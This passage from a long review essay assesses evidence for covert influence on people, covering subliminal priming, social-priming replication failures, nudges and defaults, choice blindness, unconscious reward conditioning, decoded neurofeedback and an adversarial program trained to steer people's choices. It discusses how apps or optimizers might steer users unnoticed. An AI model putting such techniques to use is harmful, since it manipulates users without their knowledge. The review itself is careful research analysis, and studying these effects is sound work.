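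Attempts to form new attitudes have mostly failed too. People who repeatedly see a neutral object together with something pleasant often come to like the object more. Researchers have largely found no such change when they kept people from consciously noticing the pairing, for example by flashing one of the images very briefly or placing it slightly away from where people were looking. This is more discouraging than the anchoring result for a company that wants to make people like its brand without their awareness, because pairing a product with pleasant things is a standard method of visible advertising.

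### The case for effects that depend on a need

Defenders of subliminal persuasion reasonably explain many of these failures by arguing that a hidden stimulus can act on an existing motive but cannot create one. The Lipton Ice result fits this view, as does an earlier study. In *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002) flashed words related to thirst. The words changed people's behavior and made an advertisement aimed at thirst more persuasive, but only for people who were already thirsty. Bermeitinger and colleagues (2009) reported the same pattern for a brand of dextrose pills. People took more of the pills after hidden exposure to the brand name, but only if they were tired.

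*Unconscious affective reactions to masked happy versus angry faces influence consumption behavior* is the study closest to the worry about undetectable influence. It reports that hidden happy and angry faces had opposite effects on how much thirsty people drank and how much they valued the drink, though the participants reported no change in how they felt. If that result is right, asking users about their mood would not reveal this kind of influence.

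Several groups have reported this dependence on need, using different products, so a single lucky result is unlikely to explain all of it. But the groups worked before preregistration was common, and most such effects shrink when someone repeats the experiment under stricter rules. Researchers can also find a condition like "it only works on thirsty people" by chance if they divide their participants in enough ways. The second Würzburg experiment avoided that problem by testing only thirsty people, and it found no effect. The defenders' case is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it with the kind of large preregistered study that discredited subliminal anchoring.

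Even if the effect is real, it is limited. It might lead a thirsty person to choose one drink over another, which is worth money to a drinks company, but it would not make someone buy a drink they had no use for. Warning people may weaken it further. The British Psychological Society reported on a 2013 experiment by Verwijmeren and colleagues in which telling people about subliminal messages helped protect them, although the link between the warning and the choice was more obvious than it would be in ordinary life.

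It may be easier for software than for Gafford's intelligence officer to reach people when the right motive is active. For example, people who open a food-delivery app are usually hungry.

### How long it lasts, and what a phone could do

According to Tal and Mudrik, unconscious effects typically last no more than a few hundred milliseconds. This is the best-supported limit on what hidden words can do, and it is hard to reconcile with the studies of drinks and pills, where people made their choice later. Defenders of those studies can reply that an active need makes the effect last longer, but this is the least-supported part of their case.

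The effect's short duration is less of an obstacle for software than it was for a movie theater, because an app controls when a button appears and could flash a word or image just before it. But the laboratory effect is a gain in speed on a task people have practiced for hundreds of trials, and a user deciding whether to buy something usually takes longer than a few hundred milliseconds.

Ordinary screens are fast enough to show such brief flashes. They draw 60 images a second, so the shortest possible flash is about 17 milliseconds, and the primes in Van den Bussche's analysis lasted more than 40 milliseconds on average. Hiding the flash is harder because it needs a mask in the same place immediately afterward, which would look strange on a normal web page but could pass in a game or a busy video. In the car-price experiment, which used ordinary 60-hertz screens, people picked the right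 number 5.7 times out of 10 when asked to guess, and a third of them noticed the flickering, although the instructions had mentioned it.

Adjusting the flash to each person helps only partly. Tal and Mudrik's participants first completed 200 trials so that the software could find their thresholds. Even then, 74 of the 269 participants scored above chance on at least one awareness test, while only about one in ten would be expected to do so by luck. A commercial app couldn't put its users through 200 trials without their noticing, so it would have to estimate their thresholds in some other way.

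Van den Bussche and colleagues found that priming grew stronger as the primes became easier to see, so there is less reason to hide them than popular accounts suggest. A system that was optimized for clicks and could vary how long a word stayed on the screen would therefore probably end up showing it long enough for people to read.

Much less is known about sound. Van den Bussche and colleagues left spoken primes out of their analysis, and the self-help tapes are poor evidence because they may not have contained any speech. A phone can play a word very quietly, but how much of it reaches the listener depends on the volume setting, headphones and room noise, so the same recording could be inaudible on a bus and clear in a quiet bedroom.

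## Experiments with visible cues whose influence goes unrecognized

People can see a cue clearly without connecting it to what they do next. Psychologists who study social priming claim that this happens often, and that an incidental word or image can change how people behave as well as which related words come to mind.

### The walking experiment

In 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows ran the most famous of these experiments, the one on old age that Pratte and Rouder did not want to call subliminal. They gave students scrambled sentences to put in order, supposedly as a language test. Half of the students got sentences containing words associated with old age. An assistant then secretly timed each student's walk down the hallway. Those who had read these words walked more slowly, and only 1 of 19 participants seemed aware that the words had influenced them.

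Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a blog post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, reports effect sizes of d = 1.04 in the first run and 0.79 in a second, with 30 people in each. An effect of 1.04 is very large for a few words on a language test. It means a random student from the old-age group would be slower than a random student from the other group about 77% of the time.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, tried to repeat the result with 120 students in Brussels. They replaced the assistant's stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors and kept the experimenters from knowing which sentences each student had received. The students who read old-age words showed no sign of slowing. They took 6.27 seconds to walk the hallway, and the others took 6.39.

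Next, they tested whether an experimenter's expectations could produce the effect. They told half of ten new experimenters that the old-age words would make people walk slowly and the other half that the words would make people walk fast, and they let all ten see who had read the words. When the experimenters expected slow walking, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for people who had read the words and 6.52 for those who had not. When the experimenters expected fast walking, the times were 6.07 and 6.01, with no real difference between them. The experimenters also used stopwatches, and those who expected fast walking recorded an increase in speed that did not appear in the sensor data.

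The experimenters' expectations seem to have mattered more than the words. People tested by someone who expected them to be slow took 6.75 seconds on average, whether or not they had read the words, compared with 6.04 for the rest. Doyen and colleagues suspected that experimenters unwittingly changed their own pace and gestures and that participants copied them. If so, participants were influenced without recognizing it, but by the experimenter's manner rather than the words. There were only five experimenters on each side, so some of the gap could also reflect differences between the individual experimenters.

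Bargh replied that his own experimenter had not known who was in which group. He also argued that Doyen's team had used so many old-age words that people may have noticed the theme, and that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. The results give some support to his point about noticing. Of the students who read the words, only four said that the sentences had to do with old people, but when these students had to choose among four pictures of social groups, they picked the elderly person more often than chance would predict. However, 96% of all participants saw no link between the sentences and their walking. The theme was therefore partly visible, and participants would not have recognized any influence on their walking, but the words did not have one.

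Schimmack points out that a Dutch team led by Ap Dijksterhuis had a disappointing result before Doyen did. In 1998, the team compared the same two conditions and found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant. Their article was about something else, so few readers took it as a failed replication. Schimmack combined 15 tests of old-age priming published by 2012 and corrected them for publication bias, which gave an average of d = 0.42. If that was the true effect, an experiment with 30 people would have had about a 20% chance of finding it, and Bargh's two successes in a row would have had about a 4% chance.

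### Seventy replications

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 attempts to repeat social-priming experiments as closely as possible, covering 49 original findings. The original experiments reported an average effect of d = 0.72 with about 63 participants each. The replications averaged 434 participants, and 94% of them found a smaller effect than the original.

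The results depended almost entirely on who ran the replication. In 18 of the 70, the team included at least one author of the original paper. Those replications had an average effect of 0.40, and 12 were statistically significant in the original direction. The other 52, run by independent teams, had an average effect of 0.002, and none was significant in the original direction. If priming had no effect, about one of the 52 would still be expected to reach significance in that direction by chance.

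Defenders of priming have suggested that the independent teams lacked the original researchers' skill, or that the effects depend on subtle features of the setting. Mac Giolla and colleagues find this hard to believe, since more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications and all 52 of their attempts would have had to go wrong. Bias in the original teams' work is a simpler explanation. Researchers who expect an effect can choose among analyses, stop collecting data when the results suit them, or leave a failure unpublished, and preregistration limits the first two. Only 1 of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43.

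The 95% confidence interval for the independent average runs from −0.03 to 0.03, which excludes effects as large as those in the original papers. But it includes 0.02, an effect that could still be useful to a large shopping site.

### Why other researchers still defend priming

In *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai, Yang and colleagues drew on a much larger body of work and reached the opposite conclusion. They combined 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.37, which they called solid evidence that priming is real. Schimmack, in another piece, *Priming* (Replication Index, 2026), argues that their own results do not support that conclusion.

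Part of the disagreement is about unpublished studies. Dai and colleagues found signs of publication bias and tried several corrections, each of which depends on an assumption about which results go unpublished. If researchers publish significant results in either direction and leave out only the null ones, the corrected average effect is 0.27 even under severe bias. If they publish mainly results that are significant in the direction they predicted, the same method gives 0.03. Dai and colleagues preferred the two-directional assumption because their collection contains negative effects as well as positive ones, and they report that a different method gave a positive average even under severe one-directional bias. But priming researchers usually predict a direction, and an experiment in which words about old age made people walk faster would have been hard to publish as a success. The one-directional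 assumption therefore seems at least as realistic, so the average cannot settle the disagreement.

Schimmack also objects that Dai and colleagues report no prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall. A confidence interval shows only how precisely researchers know the average effect. Dai and colleagues' estimates imply that true effects vary between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.4 and 1.15, and almost one in five is negative, so researchers could not be confident even about the direction of a given prime's effect.

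The variation would help an optimizer only if it reflected real differences between cues. The optimizer could then try hundreds of cues and keep the few with large effects, even if the average cue did not work. The independent replications suggest that the differences are not real. Mac Giolla and colleagues found that chance alone could explain virtually all of the variation among those 52 results, as one would expect if the cues were equally ineffective. Much of the variation in the older studies probably came from small samples and flexible analysis.

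Schimmack's most damaging figure is the average for preregistered effects, d = 0.02, compared with 0.37 for the rest. Dai and colleagues do report this figure in their paper, but they give it little weight because it rests on only 13 effects, mostly from replications. They argue that researchers who run replications also make choices that can produce a null result. They are right that the figure is weak evidence by itself, since its confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.24, but it is consistent with the much more precise average from the independent replications.

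The same pattern appears elsewhere in the literature. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments on reminders of money, in which 62% of ordinary studies but only 11% of preregistered ones had positive results. They also discuss a report that call-center workers raised nearly 30% more money after seeing a photograph of a woman winning a race. In a review of such workplace studies, the average effect was 0.68, twice the 0.34 that another meta-analysis estimated for openly giving people a goal. It is hard to see why a photograph would work better than telling people what to aim for.

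So the two sides agree on many of the numbers but ask different questions. Dai and colleagues ask whether the average of all reported effects is above zero, and they treat failed replications as signs that the effects depend on context. Schimmack asks whether anyone can choose a prime, predict its effect in advance and get that result. A company that wanted to use priming would need to be able to do this, and so far no one can.

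Even if the average of 0.37 were correct, it would be weak evidence about awareness. About 84% of the effects came from visible primes, and only 38% came from studies that questioned participants step by step about what they had suspected.

### Learning to like a cartoon character

A more modest claim is that visible cues can change what people like. In the surveillance task, which Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced in 2001, participants watch a stream of pictures and words and press a key whenever a particular cartoon character appears. Two other characters, irrelevant to the task, also appear, one always beside something pleasant, such as the word "terrific", and the other always beside something unpleasant. Olson and Fazio reported that people came to prefer the character paired with pleasant things, even if they could not say what it had appeared with.

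*Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (Moran, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered replication with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories. Under Olson and Fazio's rule, participants count as aware only if they correctly describe both pairings in answer to open questions. Participants who did not count as aware preferred the character paired with pleasant items by 0.12 (Hedges's g, which is almost the same as d in a large sample). Under three stricter rules, which excluded between 28% and 49% of participants, the effects were between 0.03 and 0.05, and none was statistically significant.

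The results under the four rules did not differ significantly from each other, which left room for disagreement. Olson and Fazio considered the replication an unqualified success. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues disagreed in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task* (2022), a reanalysis by some of the same researchers. The original rule counted people as unaware even if they remembered one pairing, or knew that there were pairings but mixed them up. The effect was 0.36 among these 333 partly aware people, but only 0.05, which could easily be chance, among the 1,007 who reported nothing systematic. When Kurdi and colleagues excluded everyone whom any of the four rules classed as aware, the effect among the remaining 665 was 0.00.

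The awareness tests were poor, however. Nearly half of the participants got inconsistent results, counting as aware on a harder test but unaware on an easier one. Under one rule, the share who counted as aware ranged from 15% in one laboratory to 74% in another. The questions also came at the end, so some people may have noticed the pairings and then forgotten them. People who reported no pairings may have paid less attention and therefore learned less.

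The dispute is also about a stricter kind of unawareness than covert influence requires. A person can remember that a character kept appearing beside nice words and still believe they chose it for its face. The questionnaire asked what people had noticed about the pairings, but not whether they thought the pairings had affected their choices. The partly aware group could therefore include many cases of unrecognized influence. The effect in that group, 0.36, is larger than the effect of Ascend's winning web page.

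There could also be a tiny effect among people who notice nothing. Moran and colleagues calculated that a study would need 8,723 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03. That is more people than any psychology laboratory can easily recruit, but a popular website can have that many visitors in an hour.

### Defaults and other nudges

Some visible features of a choice have large, well-established effects. The clearest example is the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported on a large American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change, who had to sign up themselves.

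If inclinations to save follow a bell curve, this difference corresponds to a d of about 1.1. Bargh's first walking experiment reported an effect almost as large from a few words. A default works for an obvious reason, which is that it changes what happens to people who never get around to deciding. The walking result has no such obvious explanation, since reading a word like "Florida" doesn't change the hallway people walk down.

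Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change to how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. How well nudges work in general is much less clear. According to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025), Mertens and colleagues combined over 440 effects from more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of d = 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the data by averaging over several statistical models and found no remaining evidence of an effect after correcting for missing studies. A separate reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), objected to drawing a general conclusion about effectiveness from studies whose results vary so much.

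A comparison with nudge units, teams that run such interventions for governments and companies, avoids much of this problem. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* (2021) cites an analysis in which nudges in academic journals had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for those of nudge units. The gap probably comes largely from publication bias, although the two groups also tested different nudges.

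Maier and colleagues' result undermines the idea that small changes in presentation generally have large effects. But it averages over defaults, reminders, labels and rearranged cafeterias, so it is weak evidence about any one of them, including defaults. Automatic enrollment, which is a default, has raised participation in many workplaces since 2001. An optimizer that can vary everything on a page is more likely to gain from a preselected box than from a well-chosen adjective.

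Nudges such as defaults also do not seem to depend on people being unaware of them. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on emotion and self-control, reports that telling people about a nudge does not change how susceptible they are to it, but that it matters whether they already wanted the option. Existing wishes mattered in a similar way in the studies of thirsty people and drinks. If disclosure makes no difference, a label saying "this box was ticked in advance to encourage you" might do little to protect users, unlike the warning about subliminal messages in Verwijmeren's experiment.

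### Why people cannot say what moved them

Experiments on people's explanations for their own behavior have held up better than those on social priming. In their influential 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often unaware of the link between a stimulus and their response, even when they are fully aware of both. The kinds of unawareness they distinguished, which Doyen and colleagues list, are close to Gafford's.

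In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. The shoppers attributed their choices to the knit, sheerness or workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

The denials were not all wrong. A quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right even if position had no effect, so position may have made no difference to many who chose that pair. The experiment was also small, but it shows that a group's choices can lean in one direction without any member being able to report the cause. The same thing happens when an A/B test finds that a button on the right gets more clicks.

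Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people do not observe the causes of their behavior directly, but give whatever explanation seems plausible. In several of their experiments, outsiders who read only a description of the situation guessed the same causes that participants had reported. This would also explain why buyers of self-help tapes reported improvements that matched the label. People would overlook a real influence if it seemed implausible, and could credit a plausible cause that had no effect.

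Research on choice blindness shows that people can readily explain a choice they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in some trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at the time, or about 26% counting those who said later that they had suspected something. Many of the others gave reasons that could only apply to the rejected face, such as liking earrings that the chosen woman was not wearing.

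Later experiments used more familiar choices. In 2010, Hall and colleagues asked 180 supermarket customers to pick between two jams or two teas, then secretly gave them the other one when they tasted or smelled their choice again. Customers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In a 2012 survey on moral questions, the same group reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them, and 69% of the 160 participants accepted at least one of the reversed versions as their own view.

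Some participants may have noticed a swap but been too polite to mention it, so the true detection rates may be higher. The stakes were also low, and people would presumably notice a swap in a major choice, such as which house to buy. More importantly, these experiments tested what people believed about a choice after making it, so a low detection rate does not show that anything influenced the choice itself.

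The evidence that people often cannot report why they acted is therefore much stronger than the evidence that trivial cues have strong effects on them. A visible feature that affects behavior could easily go unrecognized, so asking users would be a poor way to detect its influence. An optimizer would still have to find such a feature, though, and the record of social priming research suggests that few incidental words or images affect behavior.

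## Experiments that reward behavior without the person knowing

If someone gets a reward each time they do a certain thing, they tend to do it more often. Psychologists call this operant or instrumental conditioning, and it is the laboratory method closest to what an optimizer does. Unlike in priming, the response comes first and the reward that follows makes it more frequent, much as clicks made some wording more frequent in Meta's ad-writing model, except that here the person is the learner. Whoever gives the rewards must be able to detect the response but doesn't need to know why the person makes it. Researchers disagree about whether people must work out what earns the reward before it changes what they do.

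### Greenspoon's plural nouns

In 1955, the psychologist Joel Greenspoon published an experiment in which students said any words that came to mind. Whenever a student said a plural noun, the experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm". The students began saying more plural nouns, and most could not say what had prompted the murmur. The experiment resembles Gafford's example of the interrogator who says "Right".

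Don Dulany objected in 1961 that a student could have a wrong theory that still led them to say the rewarded words. A student who says "diamonds" and hears approval may decide that the experimenter wants jewels, and continue with "rubies" and "emeralds". Nearly all of these words are plural, so the count of plural nouns rises. In the interview afterwards, the student describes a rule about jewels, and the researcher records that the student was unaware of the real rule. Dulany found that students with such theories accounted for the increase. Greenwald, who helped test the self-help tapes, lists Dulany's paper among the criticisms of unconscious reward learning.

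Other results supported the same conclusion. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* describes an experiment that replaced the usual interview with an objective test of whether people knew the rule. Only those who knew it improved, and longer training did not help. William Verplanck had argued in *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior* that anyone could easily condition people's movements. When he had a class try to reproduce Greenspoon's effect, most of the student experimenters failed with every person they tested. One participant who did produce plural nouns said that the experimenter liked nouns.

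William Brewer of the University of Illinois took the objection furthest. In 1972 he gave everyone in his department a draft chapter, claiming in its title that there was "no convincing evidence" for conditioning in adult humans. He later called the accompanying letter, *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, "extraordinarily naive" because it expressed faith that the best ideas would win.

People who knew the rule tended to improve more, but this doesn't show whether the knowledge or the improvement came first. A student who happens to say more plurals hears more murmurs, and so has more chances to notice the pattern. Some experimenters also found clear gains among people who could not state the rule in two interviews. But interviews were a crude measure of awareness. In one experiment, interviewers classed only 72.5% of participants who had received information about the rule beforehand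 as aware of it, compared with 65% of ordinary participants.

Dulany's objection is a serious problem for the claim that rewards work on people automatically, but it gives less reason to dismiss covert influence. The student listing jewels knew that approval mattered and was trying to get it, but was wrong about what earned it. Similarly, someone who posts online for attention could be wrong about what attracts it and still gradually post more of what the site rewards.

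### Twitches too small to notice

One way around Dulany's objection is to reward something people do not know they are doing. Hefferline, Keenan and Harford did this in *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects* (1959), using a twitch of the left thumb too small to see. Electrodes on the hand picked up the muscle's electrical activity, and a meter displayed the amplified signal.

Participants sat in a reclining chair and listened to music through earphones. For each person, the experimenter first chose a size of twitch that occurred no more than once every minute or two. Then a loud hum began over the music. Whenever the experimenter saw a twitch of the right size on the meter, he pressed a key that silenced the hum for 15 seconds, or delayed its return by 15 seconds if it was already off. Four well-spaced twitches a minute would have kept the hum off.

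Hefferline and colleagues recruited 24 adults but lost half of the records to equipment failures, electrical interference and people who would not sit still. They divided the remaining 12 into four groups of three and told each group something different:

- People who believed the study was about noise and body tension twitched more and more often during the hour of conditioning. They were astounded to learn afterwards that they had controlled the hum.
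- People who knew that some invisible response would stop the hum, but not which one, also twitched more. Two soon gave up looking for it. The third claimed to have found it in a routine of rowing movements with both hands, wriggling ankles, a shift of the jaw and breathing out.
- Of the people who knew it was a tiny thumb twitch, two showed no conditioning. They were so busy twitching on purpose that the small twitches had little chance to occur.
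- People who knew this and could also watch the meter for the first half hour silenced the hum most often. They continued to do so after the experimenters took the meter away.

People who knew the rule therefore did worse unless they could also see the meter. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward works only when people have a conscious theory of what earns it, but the evidence is thin. Only three people knew nothing about what was going on, and the experimenter judged by eye which twitches to reward. No comparison group heard the hum stop at random, so the noise itself might have made people twitch more.

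In *Proprioceptive Discrimination of a Covert Operant without Its Observation by the Subject*, a 1963 follow-up, a tone sounded after each twitch as a signal to press a key. The experimenters gradually faded the tone to silence, but the participant still pressed the key after twitching and still reported hearing the tone. If the account is right, the twitch itself had become the cue, while the participant attributed the key presses to the tone.

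With larger movements, awareness seems to help people learn. *When Money Is Not Enough*, a 2014 study of rewarded arm movements, used a procedure much like an optimizer's. Reaches to one side of a person's current direction were more likely to succeed. As the person's average direction shifted, the rewarded zone shifted with it, up to 25 degrees from the start. Knowing that direction mattered was critical to how well people learned. Those who did not know also varied their movements less, so they tried fewer movements that might have been rewarded.

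### Learning from cues nobody could see

People in Hefferline's experiment were unaware of their own response, while the best-known modern experiment hid the cue instead. Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, flashed abstract symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds, with a mask before and after each one. Participants then chose whether to press a button. One choice was safe, and the other was a gamble whose result depended on the hidden symbol. One symbol won £1, another lost £1 and a third did nothing. Participants saw the result of each gamble, and the experimenters told them to follow their intuition.

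The 20 participants each completed three sessions of 120 trials, with new symbols in each session. They won £7.50 on average, where guessing would have earned nothing. If each symbol appeared equally often, they gambled on about 61% of the winning trials and 42% of the losing ones. By the end, they chose correctly 63% of the time. When the experimenters later showed them the symbols openly, the participants said they had never seen them, but they liked the winning symbols better than the losing ones.

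To check awareness, Pessiglione and colleagues flashed two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked whether they differed. Participants were right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. But with 120 trials, an individual had to score about 59% to count as better than chance. Someone who could see a little would usually have passed as unaware. Comparing two flashes three seconds apart may also be harder than recognizing a fragment of a symbol that repeatedly appears before a win. The researchers dropped two more people who could describe parts of the symbols. Both had won unusually large amounts, so seeing even a little evidently helped a lot.

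Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found the effect again, but only when people were attending to the place where the hidden cue appeared. Lina Skora and several groups of colleagues then failed to find it in a series of experiments:

- Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, ran one experiment based on the original and another with a shorter delay and a directly pleasant reward in place of money. People learned nothing in either.
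- Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, planned a registered replication that followed the 2008 design. FORRT lists the result, published in 2023, as a failure to replicate.
- Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, also measured heartbeats, which slow briefly after a mistake. When people had seen the cue, the gap between beats grew about 23 milliseconds longer after a loss than after a win. When they had not seen it, the difference was about 1 millisecond.
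- Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, let people learn from visible symbols first, which they did easily. The same people could not use what they had learned once the symbols were masked.

On the d′ scale, where zero means guessing, people in the 2024 experiment scored 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with masked ones. Skora's team had estimated the original effect at about 0.7, or about 64% correct choices. The new result makes an effect above roughly 0.17, or 53% correct, unlikely. *The value of consciousness*, published in 2025, calls these experiments rather decisive. That is true for an effect of the size first reported, but they don't rule out a much smaller one.

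Skora's standard for counting a trial as unaware was also very strict. In the 2022 and 2024 experiments, a trial counted as aware if the person judged the symbol's symmetry correctly with any confidence, even a hunch. The researchers discarded these trials, about 17% of the total. Influence can be covert without meeting such a strict standard.

Even strong habits do not seem to respond to unseen cues. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) trained people over 400 trials to take or pass on pictures of ice cream according to a symbol. They then changed which ice creams were worth taking. The old habits interfered with people's choices when the symbols were visible, but when the symbols were masked, the 75 participants in this preregistered study did no better than chance and showed no tendency to follow their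 old habits.

Even if the 2008 result is right, hiding the symbols made learning much slower. Pessiglione and colleagues say people would have learned from visible symbols in one or two trials, but with hidden symbols they responded correctly only 63% of the time after dozens of trials.

### How decoded neurofeedback works

Decoded neurofeedback hides something different. The reward is in plain view, and participants know they are trying to earn it, but they do not know which pattern of their own brain activity produces it. The founding experiment, by Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual learning incepted by decoded fMRI neurofeedback without stimulus presentation*, used the orientation of striped patches:

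1. A participant lies in an MRI scanner and looks at patches with three different orientations, 60 degrees apart. The scanner records activity in the early visual cortex, where the brain first processes what the eyes see.
2. The researchers train a classifier, a program that learns to tell from this activity which orientation the person is looking at.
3. They choose one orientation as the target and do not tell the participant.
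4. In later sessions there are no stripes. A dot in the center of the screen turns green, and the participant tries to change the activity at the back of their brain in any way they can.
5. A few seconds later a green disc appears. The more the activity resembled the target pattern, the larger the disc.
6. The participant keeps trying to make the disc larger. After several days of this, the researchers test how well the participant sees each orientation.

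ATR, the Japanese institute behind the method, says that repeating the activity pattern was enough to produce learning. According to *Real-Time fMRI in Neuroscience Research*, participants became better at detecting the target orientation than the other two, and they were unaware of which one it was. They were not shown the target during training. But the experiment had only about ten participants, and awareness is hard to rule out in such a small group. If ten people guessed among three orientations, at least seven would have to be right for the result to be clearly better than chance.

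Amano, Shibata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Associate Orientation with Color in Early Visual Areas*, extended the method to link orientation with color. According to CiNet's *Inception of color* (2016), they first mapped each participant's visual cortex and trained a classifier to recognize color. For three days, participants then looked at colorless vertical stripes, and the disc grew whenever their brain activity resembled the pattern for red. Afterwards they tended to see vertical stripes as reddish. Brown University (2016), which had scientists on the team, reports that horizontal stripes also came to look green, though less strongly.

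The effect was still there three to five months later, far longer than the influence of unseen words lasts. It probably lasted longer because neurofeedback participants practiced the same pattern over and over and received a visible reward each time.

### How well neurofeedback has held up

Huang (2016), in *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions*, disputes what changed in the 2011 experiment. He argues that participants may have become better at making decisions about what they saw, with no change in the early visual cortex. The difference matters little for covert influence, since people's judgments shifted either way.

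A more damaging possibility is that the feedback did not cause the effects. Critics of ordinary brain-scan neurofeedback have argued that placebo effects or bodily changes, such as changes in breathing, could explain many of its results. A placebo effect is a less plausible explanation here, because participants who expected to improve should have improved on all three orientations unless they had some hint of which was the target. The experimenters could have given such hints unintentionally, as experimenters seem to have done in the repeat of Bargh's walking experiment. A 2018 study of fear kept both participants and experimenters from knowing the target and still found an effect.

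Researchers have since reported using the method to change how much people like particular faces, how confident they feel in their judgments and how they react to things they fear. The face results are closest to what an advertiser would want. In 2021, Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues released brain scans from several of these studies in *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, so outsiders can check the analyses.

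But most of this record comes from one network of collaborators, centered on ATR, who applied the method to new targets with small groups. Preregistered replications of the orientation and color experiments by independent teams would be stronger evidence. Social priming also looked well supported while its original researchers did most of the testing. Decoded neurofeedback has the advantage of a more specific prediction, that the change should appear for the target and not for the alternatives, but as of 2026 it is still a promising laboratory result, not an established one.

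### What a screen cannot measure

A phone app could not run this kind of neurofeedback because it would have no basis for choosing the size of the green disc. That requires a scanner that reads brain activity and a classifier built separately for each person. A phone records taps, scrolling and viewing time, which reveal very little about which pattern is active in someone's visual cortex. Neurofeedback also needs a volunteer who will lie still over several days with nothing to do except enlarge the disc.

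A phone can still combine a visible reward with a hidden rule. Likes, points and the order of a feed can all depend on what users do, in ways nobody explains to them, and a program can design the rule. It could even reward behavior that users do not notice, such as how long a thumb rests on the screen before the next scroll. This would be closer to Hefferline's experiment than to neurofeedback. But his participants had nothing to do for an hour except listen, and silence was an immediate relief from a loud hum. A like that arrives twenty minutes after a post, while dozens of other things compete for the user's attention, is a much weaker signal of which small movement earned it.

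## Experiments in which a program searched for ways to steer people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an adversary, a program that learns to steer a person toward a chosen behavior. They gave it no theory of what influences people and let it decide what to reward, which a psychologist had decided in the experiments on hidden rewards.

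### Practicing on an imitation of people

Participants saw two squares on a screen and chose between them 100 times. A smiley face meant the choice had earned a cent, and a sad face meant it had not. Before each choice, the adversary set whether the left square, the right square, both or neither would pay. Over the game it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so neither square was better overall. Its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

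An adversary needs hundreds of thousands of practice steps, far too many to run on real people. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore built a simulated user, a model of human responses that an optimizer can practice on:

1. They took the records of 484 people who had played the game with no adversary, and trained a small neural network to predict each pick from the picks and rewards before it.
2. They froze this network and let the adversary play against it. The adversary scored a point whenever the imitation picked the target, and reinforcement learning made the placements that led to points more likely.
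3. They ran the trained adversary on 157 new people. The imitation now followed each person's picks and kept updating its prediction of the next one, and the adversary used this to place the rewards.

The new participants picked the target 70% of the time. With equal rewards on both squares, one would expect about 50%.

The adversary had reached 76.4% against the imitation, so about a quarter of the shift disappeared with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. The imitation had also learned only from ordinary games, so it may predict poorly in the unusual situations an adversary creates. A search for whatever influences the imitation will also exploit some of its mistakes, much as Ascend's search favored pages that had done well by chance.

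An adversary's success at steering people depends heavily on how closely the imitation it trains on matches them. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard mathematical model that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and mostly picks the option with the higher estimate. This adversary got Q-learning to pick the target 73.4% of the time, but got the imitation of people to pick it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the imitation of people did similarly badly against Q-learning, at 55.2%. Each adversary had learned to exploit the habits of the learner it trained on, not a weakness common to all learners.

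### Burning the other rewards

Participants saw the result only for the square they had picked, and never learned whether the other one would have paid. The adversary placed target rewards where people were likely to find them and "burned" the others by placing them where people were unlikely to look. In this made-up example, the left square is the target:

| Pick | Predicted chance of left | Squares that pay | Person picks | Person sees |
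|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Left | Left | Smiley face |
| 2 | 65% | Left | Left | Smiley face |
| 3 | 80% | Right | Left | Sad face |
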